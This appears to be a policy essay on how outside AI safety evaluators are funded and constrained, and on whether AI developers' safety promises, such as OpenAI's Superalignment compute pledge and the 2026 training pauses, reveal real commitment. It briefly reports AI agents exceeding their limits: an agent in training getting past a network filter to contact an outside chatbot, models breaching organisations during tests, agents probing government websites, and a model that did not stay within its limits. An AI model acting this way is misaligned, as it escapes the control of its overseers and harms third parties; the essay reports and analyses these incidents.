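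The medical findings may not fully apply to AI. A drug company wants to hear that its drug is safe, whereas a developer that funds safety research is often paying people to find faults in its models, and Anthropic has published some alarming ones. A finding that a model can deceive people may even improve a developer's reputation. The developer would be less pleased to learn that its favourite safety method doesn't work, that it broke one of its own commitments, or that it should not release a model. An economist looking for bias should therefore count what grantees write about companies rather than about models.

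### Who pays the evaluators?

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, and both had money from elsewhere, so neither needed a fee from OpenAI to survive. METR refuses funding from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months and roughly twice the size of the whole Alignment Project. Redwood got its $36 million from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

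An evaluator with its own money may still be unable to publish what it finds. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI reproduced parts of its contracts with organisations that test models before launch. These testers must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved critical-sounding work such as Apollo's report on OpenAI's o1 model. The outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms are also confidential, so an evaluator may not be free to tell readers what it agreed to. These terms cover testing before a launch, so they don't show what METR and Redwood accepted for the Hugging Face review.

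METR has been unusually frank about the pressure to stay on good terms with companies. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of risks at several developers, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains how it dealt with them. METR says its work relies on strong relationships with companies, which affected the pilot's design. It offered the companies a "silent exit" and objected to redactions only when they crossed a fairly high bar. In some cases it decided against making an unflattering claim. But it kept control of the final text, and sent the companies a draft a week ahead as notice, not for approval.

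METR may have had good editorial reasons for each omission, but it said its relationship with the companies influenced its judgement, even though none of them was funding it. An outside group that refuses a developer's money has one less reason to hold back, but it still needs the developer to give it access again next year.

### What happened to the September promises

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access, then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They could not access customer data, legally privileged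 material or the design of Anthropic's models.

Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

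In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Under these terms, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is believable, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to a competitor. It would also be useful to lawmakers deciding whether to slow that research down, who now have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

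METR could at least tell readers that its conclusions rested on undisclosed evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If it had not been allowed to say this, readers would have seen a thinly supported report and might have concluded that METR had found very little.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the business ties between the two companies are in tension with this standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open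 letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but its managers still have an incentive to protect the partnership.

Paying evaluators does solve a practical problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own money. This keeps the nonprofits independent of Anthropic's payments but limits the work to groups that already have a rich donor.

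OpenAI's arrangements with its four evaluators are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. METR may set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the area where a developer has most reason to fear what evaluators might find.

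The table compares four arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; restrictions on using what employees say |
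| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's terms are better than a simple approval clause because Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions and report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. But employees also have to be willing to talk, and some may say less to an assessor after hearing the dismissed safety researchers' account of why they lost their jobs.

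OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The case of Goodfire shows why they are needed. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a less principled evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the company it was assessing, even if that company had never paid it anything.

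### Philanthropy, and where its money may come from

A philanthropic funder can pay for work that no developer would want, including work critical of all of them. Coefficient Giving is large enough to do this for years. It has given away $7 billion, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It expects to give $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

A philanthropist's beliefs also affect which researchers get funded. Coefficient's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and they took catastrophic AI risk seriously long before most people did. Smith reports that some critics in the industry think these fears are overstated. Those critics could apply the industrial selection argument to Coefficient as easily as others apply it to OpenAI.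 Unlike OpenAI, though, Coefficient doesn't sell the models its grantees study, so it doesn't lose sales when they find problems.

That difference may shrink. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, many of their employees will become rich enough to be important donors. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10 per cent a year, that would be

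$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion,

which Berger rounds to about $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so the new money would add about 6 per cent. The projection depends on the share prices, on a spending rate that nobody has promised, and on the listings going ahead.

Most of this money would probably go to other causes. Fortune, for example, describes a campaign among AI workers and others that raised $2.3 million to help farm animals. But AI safety is a small field, and even 1 per cent of the money would be $370 million a year, about ten times the Alignment Project's total fund.

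Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $40 million, half of it from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. It publishes a damning report on Anthropic, the share price falls by 10 per cent, and these donors' gifts fall in proportion. The evaluator loses $2 million, or 5 per cent of its budget, which is a setback but hardly enough to keep it quiet. If a general collapse in AI shares cut the value of the donors' shares by 80 per cent, the evaluator would lose $16 million, perhaps just as the developers were cutting their own safety staff.

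Donors' opinions may influence what outsiders study and say more than the share price does. An Anthropic employee who thinks her company is the careful one will favour evaluators who agree, and will see this as good judgement. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger says "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But employees also know the dangers well, and some have resigned over them. A few of the most demanding funders of outside scrutiny could turn out to be former employees of the companies.

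METR refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, and it will forgo more money as those employees get richer. Such a rule is also hard to apply when money passes through a fund. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than herself and Moskovitz. An evaluator that turned down an employee's cheque could still receive that person's money in a grant from a pooled fund, unless the fund kept it separate.

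Funds can reduce the problem by selling donated shares as soon as they receive them. A later fall in the share price then can't shrink the donation, although the donor may still own other shares and hope they rise. The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed to the problem because nearly all its wealth is still in OpenAI.

### Which safeguards work?

Letting someone else choose the projects, as OpenAI did with its gift to the Alignment Project, is a good way to guard against favouritism. But OpenAI can still decide next year whether to give to that fund or to another whose interests suit it better. Committing to several years of funding and paying it in advance would prevent this.

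Pooling money from several donors helps researchers who worry about having their grants renewed, since no single donor can end their funding. It works less well when all the donors are rivals in the same business. A study showing that every frontier model fails in the same way would embarrass all four companies behind the AI Safety Fund, so the fund's philanthropic donors do more to keep it independent than a fifth developer would.

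Disclosing ties takes little effort, and every grantee should do it. If officials had known which comments came from charities funded by a company, they could have read them more sceptically. But readers can't tell from a disclosure how much to discount a finding, and they may dismiss good work because of who paid for it.

Publication rights matter most for evaluators inside a company. METR's right to describe what Anthropic removed is a protection, but Anthropic still decides what counts as a secret. A neutral referee allowed to read the redacted passages could settle disputes without making the passages public. Hiring one would cost little compared with the salaries of six embedded researchers.

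These safeguards do much less to protect evaluators' access to models. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their own evaluators, so either could replace a troublesome one when its term ended and truthfully say that it still welcomed outside scrutiny. The compulsory testing that Amodei has proposed would remove much of that power if developers could not pick their own evaluators.

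## What happens to safety commitments when they become expensive?

When testing is voluntary, a developer can withdraw its evaluators' access if they become a nuisance. It can also cut a safety team's budget or abandon a promise to halt training. A company's choices when safety commitments become inconvenient are better evidence of its motives than its announcements. OpenAI promised a safety team computing power that, by several insiders' accounts, the team never received. It later held back a model it had planned to sell. Four developers have loosened their promises to stop dangerous work, but two of them have since stopped some of it.

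### What an expensive act can reveal

*Job Market Signaling*, a 1973 paper by the economist Michael Spence, explains how an action can reveal something that words can't. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant will claim to be able. A difficult degree can show that an applicant is able even if it teaches nothing the employer needs, as long as less able people find it too much trouble to finish. The degree is a costly signal, an act that people who lack the quality it signals would not find worthwhile.

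Suppose, using invented figures, that a reputation for caring about safety is worth $100 million to a developer because it makes hiring easier and reassures officials. An uncommitted company wants only the reputation, while a committed one also values the safety result itself at $60 million. If an act costs *c* million dollars and convinces everyone that the company cares about safety, the uncommitted company gains 100 − *c* and the committed one gains 160 − *c*.

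| Cost of the act | Uncommitted company's gain | Committed company's gain | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.5m | $92.5m | $152.5m | Nothing, since both would do it |
| $130m | −$30m | $30m | The company is committed |
| $200m | −$100m | −$40m | Neither would do it |

The cheapest act in the table costs as much as OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. Any price between $100 million and $160 million separates the two companies, because only the committed one would pay it. In Spence's model, the able student finds the degree easier to earn. Here the act costs both companies the same, but the committed one values the safety it gets in return at $60 million.

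Real observers don't know what a good reputation is worth to a company, so seeing the $130 million act should not make them certain that the company is committed. Suppose a committed company would carry out the act 80 times in 100, and an uncommitted one 20 times in 100 because its managers sometimes overrate publicity. Seeing the act then multiplies the odds of commitment by four, so an observer who put the probability of commitment at 50 per cent should raise it to 80 per cent.

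The value of being believed also changes. A company that is about to sell shares, or whose agents have just attacked somebody, might gain $200 million from looking careful. Careful and careless companies would then both pay $130 million, so the spending wouldn't show which ones are careful. Expensive acts are therefore hardest to interpret when public attention is greatest.

A sincere company may also fail to act. A start-up with $50 million in the bank can't spend $130 million, whatever its founders believe. A rich company's leaders may think the act would do harm. If a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead, the $60 million benefit might become a $60 million loss. The committed company would then gain only $40 million from an act that costs $130 million, so it would refuse too.

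Promises are weaker evidence than acts because a company benefits from a promise before it has to keep it. Suppose a promise brings a company $40 million in goodwill and breaking it costs $25 million in lost trust. A company that never meant to keep the promise still comes out $15 million ahead. Outsiders can change that only if they can tell when the promise has been broken, and OpenAI's best-known safety promise was hard to check from the start.

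### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of its alignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that AI systems much smarter than people could lead to human extinction and gave the team four years to learn how to control them. OpenAI said the work would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

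The team planned to use the chips, for example, to train misaligned models on purpose and check that its methods caught the worst of them. OpenAI also offered outsiders Fast Grants for related research, but those cost far less than a fifth of a frontier developer's computing.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and not a fifth of everything it would use later. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing by then, and went on to use 50, 150, 450 and 1,350 units over the next four years. The team's share is 20 units. Spread evenly, that is 5 units a year, or 10 per cent of the company's computing in the first year and less than half of one per cent in the fourth. Over the whole period it comes to

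20 ÷ 2,000 = 1 per cent.

The growth rate is invented, but OpenAI's computing did grow quickly, so the promise would have become easier to keep every year.

OpenAI did not set a timetable either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, quotes a source who said the team never learned how the company would calculate the share. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Chips were scarce in 2023, so waiting until the fourth year would have suited OpenAI best, but computing power that arrived so late would have been nearly useless to a team that had to finish in four years.

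It wasn't even clear who would get the computing power. OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its main bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute. A manager could therefore count another group's safety experiments towards the 20 per cent, although people close to the company took the promise to be for Superalignment.

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised amount of computing power. OpenAI divided its computing among teams every quarter, and Superalignment's share was much smaller than promised. Teams could ask for extra chips between the quarterly meetings, but managers routinely turned Superalignment down. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

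The team still published an important paper in December 2023 on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. One source said that the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented losing an argument over resources. But they also had good reason to withhold their names, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never used it and would remove it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the team's computing power. Its allocation records would settle the question, but matching accounts from six people, together with Leike's public account, are strong evidence that the team was short of chips.

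Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. He also said safety culture had lost out to "shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended his posts by urging OpenAI's remaining staff to act with the seriousness their work deserved and saying he was counting on them to change the culture.

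OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike but defended a different approach to safety, with more testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less theoretical work on making future models safe. This is a reasonable position, because researchers can only test a method on a model that exists. But OpenAI had justified the team's creation by saying that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system, and that was still true after ten months of testing smaller models.

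That summer, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Altman replied on X in August 2024 that the company would give at least 20 per cent of its computing to safety efforts across the company. This made the promise much easier to keep, because an ordinary test of a new chatbot could now count towards it. His reply still sounded like a reaffirmation, and it might have meant more computing in total.

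Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began, which matters for judging OpenAI's motives. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and stopped working at the company after Altman returned. On their account, the team lost the only leader with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If so, OpenAI's promise may have been sincere but depended on Sutskever's influence. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. In that case, OpenAI's managers had probably never planned for the cost of their promise.

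### Does moving researchers to other teams reduce safety work?

OpenAI later dissolved two smaller groups. One, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person across most kinds of work, and worried especially that it would give a few companies too much power. Rosie Campbell, who worked there, testified in the Musk case that OpenAI told the team at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the group. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left. The Piedmont Exedra report of her testimony dates the end of Superalignment to about the same time, which is probably a mistake, since Kahn had reported it seven months earlier.

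In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public, the newsletter Platformer reported. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and the rest moved to other teams. The company called this a routine reorganisation. The team had done little technical research, so closing it probably affected safety less than closing Superalignment did.

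A reorganisation can improve safety work. A researcher who sits beside the engineers training the next model may spot a problem months before a separate team would, and can ask them to fix it. Her methods are also more likely to end up in the product. Altman and Brockman wanted this close contact between safety research and model development.

But the researcher also gets a new manager with different deadlines. Suppose 25 people work full time on controlling future systems when a company breaks up their team. Ten leave, and the other 15 spend 40 per cent of their time on the old subject. The company now has

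15 × 0.40 = 6 FTEs

working on it, down from 25, although it can truthfully say that it offered everyone a job. The other 60 per cent of those 15 people's time may go to useful safety work of another kind, such as testing the next product. The loss falls on research without a deadline, which no other team has a reason to protect.

Dissolving a safety team also leaves nobody to request chips for its work. If Superalignment couldn't get extra computing with a founder in charge and a public promise behind it, a researcher working alone in a product group is unlikely to do better.

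### What witnesses said about safety resources

According to Axios, the central question at the Musk trial was whether Musk or Altman could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Both sides therefore had reason to ask witnesses about safety work, and some answers revealed more than anything OpenAI had published.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. OpenAI had declined to give a newspaper columnist such a figure a few months earlier. Kolter's total includes the alignment team as well as staff who build guardrails, write the rules for models' behaviour and investigate misuse. It is about thirteen times the 15 technical safety researchers attributed to OpenAI in the 2025 count, and most of the gap probably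 comes from his broader definition.

One of the groups Kolter listed was Preparedness, which OpenAI broke up three months later. When asked about Superalignment and AGI Readiness, he said that other teams were doing some of their research, which could still mean a large reduction in that research.

Kolter also said his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. If OpenAI agreed and kept quiet about it at the time, these delays are better evidence of concern than a well-publicised pause. Their value as evidence depends on how long they lasted and how much OpenAI gave up, since a three-day wait for a missing test result would not be much of a sacrifice.

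Sutskever told the court that Superalignment had been doing OpenAI's most important work for the long term, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He had led the team, so he could be expected to think well of it, but as the company's chief scientist he also knew what the other teams were doing.

A lawyer cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, like that OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products need it but said that the mission doesn't necessarily. Her answer challenges the central claim of Altman's defence, that only a company able to raise large sums can make advanced AI safe. Superalignment's history partly supports both of them. The team needed more chips than a charity could have bought, as Altman's argument implies, but OpenAI had the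 chips and used them for something else.

A lawyer for Microsoft also pointed out that the OpenAI nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion. He asked David Schizer, an expert on charities hired by Musk's side, whether the nonprofit lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more if its board had done its job. Neither point shows how much money reached safety researchers, because a safety team inside the company could still be short of chips however much the nonprofit's shares were worth.

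Schizer also said that no board should accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had done this with GPT-4 Turbo, but they had asked Schizer to assume it was true, so his answer isn't evidence that it happened. Natasha McCauley, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman, testified more directly, saying that the directors had come to doubt what he told them. Such doubt makes it harder for a board to check whether a safety team is getting its share.

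Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reports that several witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. One was Achiam, who had joined the company as a safety researcher. He recalled that when Musk left in 2018, Musk seemed to want to race Google DeepMind to advanced AI and called Achiam a jackass for objecting. Achiam owned millions of dollars of OpenAI shares and had sold more than $10 million worth.

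Some former employees took a position against their own financial interest. In April 2025, twelve of them, most from safety and policy jobs, asked the court to consider their arguments in support of Musk's case. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot if Musk won. Taking that risk was a costly signal from a person instead of a company, and it is good evidence that Markov believed what he said, though it can't show that he was right.

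Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. The jury sided with OpenAI in an advisory verdict, and the judge then dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether Superalignment received the computing power it was promised.

### Promises to stop

Between 2023 and 2025 the leading developers published safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the early versions, companies promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe. Keeping such a promise could cost a company far more than a computing budget, because it might have nothing new to sell.

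| Developer | Earlier promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle (2023) | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" after safeguards (2023) | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
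| Google DeepMind | Put a model on hold, or add other protections, if it reaches a danger threshold before safeguards are ready (2024) | Presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and may adopt them only if others do (February 2025) |
| Meta | Stop developing a model with a critical risk that it can't reduce (2025) | Has since weakened the promise |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, tell the public about any adjustment, and still keep stronger protections than the rival. Outsiders could at least check whether it had told the public.

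Anthropic defended its change by arguing that a careful developer's pause could be counterproductive if others continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace. The careful developer would also lose access to the newest models, which it needs for safety research, and have less influence over governments and the rest of the industry.

The argument is sound if its assumptions hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 4 per cent when a careful company leads the field and 6 per cent when a careless one does. If both stop for a while to improve their safeguards, the chance falls to 2 per cent. The careful company should refuse to stop alone, since the careless one would then take the lead and the chance would rise to 6 per cent. It should also want a law that binds both, as Amodei later proposed.

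Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, so it could have made the same argument then. Its defenders can say that it hoped competitors and governments would copy the promise, and changed course when they didn't. A critic can answer that the company kept the promise while it required little, and dropped it when its models were approaching the point where keeping it might require a sacrifice. The timing fits both accounts. California's SB 53 may also have played a part, because it had just made such published frameworks binding, and a promise that a state can enforce is more valuable to the public but more burdensome for the company.

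The exception for competition is also easy to invoke. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and every month of delay makes the lead smaller. Two developers with equally good models could each cite the other as a reason to continue. Under the original promise, outsiders could ask whether Anthropic had finished its safeguards. Now they also have to judge how far ahead it is, which is hard when companies keep their best models private.

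### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the second half of 2026, after weakening their promises to stop. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the company's first pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes Anthropic's.

| What stopped | What came before it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | The Hugging Face break-in in July | Work resumed after two weeks |
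| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same break-in | OpenAI started it on 28 August |
| Anthropic's outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests | The pause on training environments lasted several weeks |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
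| The October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given | OpenAI shelved the release in late September |

By November, OpenAI appears to have resumed large training runs, or at least planned to. Its agreement with METR that month covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which would make little sense if OpenAI expected the pause to last.

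A short pause can fit into a release schedule that has weeks to spare, and the August pauses didn't keep OpenAI from launching a powerful model. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, restricting the most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its own pauses.

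Outsiders can't easily tell what the pauses cost. Suppose a training run uses $20 million of computing a day and the company stops it for two weeks. If the chips sit idle, the pause costs $280 million. If the company can use 70 per cent of the capacity for other work, such as serving customers, it costs

14 × $20 million × 0.30 = $84 million.

If a good reputation is worth $100 million, a company with no commitment to safety would pay $84 million for it but not $280 million. OpenAI would have to disclose how it was using its chips before anyone could tell whether an uncommitted company would have done the same.

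Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI gave up sales as well as time. The company's revenue was about $10 billion a quarter. If the model would have raised that by 2 per cent, each quarter of delay cost about $200 million. Among its competitors, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a week before the news, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after it. OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly, but this time it accepted a competitive disadvantage.

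A company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts needs the agent to stay within its instructions, so the fault OpenAI found was a product defect as well as a danger. A carmaker that holds back a car with unreliable brakes could be acting out of concern for pedestrians or fear of returns and lawsuits.

By September OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and a subpoena from California's attorney general. According to the Associated Press, it announced the wider pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI itself attributed the pause to the network breach of 20 September. The difference matters because the public might never have learned of that breach without OpenAI's report. A pause over a fault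 that only the company knew about is better evidence of concern than one over attacks on government websites. But OpenAI had both problems in the same week, so outsiders can't tell which one prompted the pause.

The planned share offerings could explain a great deal more. OpenAI was raising money that autumn at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and was preparing to list its shares. Suppose that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra carried a 5 per cent chance of another serious incident, and that such an incident would cut the company's value by 2 per cent. The expected loss is

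0.05 × 0.02 × $1.25 trillion = $1.25 billion,

about six times the $200 million of lost sales. A fall of only about a third of one per cent would be enough to make shelving the model pay. Investors had shown little sign of punishing OpenAI for the first break-in, so even that may be too much to assume. But a company about to sell shares may fear a second incident more than the first, since buyers could take it as proof that the managers had learned nothing.

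Anthropic was close to its own stock market listing when it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year, six months of their time costs $75 million. Anthropic gave up the new features they would have built. That sacrifice was much smaller than the about $1 billion a year implied by Anthropic's revenue of $6.6 million per employee, because existing customers keep paying when an engineer changes teams.

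The subjects of their new work also suggest a commercial motive. Business customers ask about security, reliability and privacy before they sign a contract, and investors ask about them before they buy shares. Better security reduces serious dangers, such as the theft of a model, but a company that wanted only to sell more would also have had good reason to make this move after its models had broken into three organisations. If the company had instead moved 150 engineers to study models that deceive their operators, a commercial motive would have been a less likely explanation.

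OpenAI's managers refused when Superalignment's researchers asked for chips to study a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. In 2026, after that danger had caused harm, the company gave up weeks of training and a planned release. Leaders who care about safety and leaders who fear a lawsuit should both respond to new evidence, so the change alone does not show which kind OpenAI has. The length of the delay may reveal more. Each month without GPT-6.1 Astra costs OpenAI sales, and the benefit of looking careful shrinks as the public loses interest in the break-in. A company that had shelved the model for show would want to release it once attention moved elsewhere, even if it still exceeded its limits in tests. OpenAI could answer that suspicion by publishing the test it failed in September and its score on the same test before any release.
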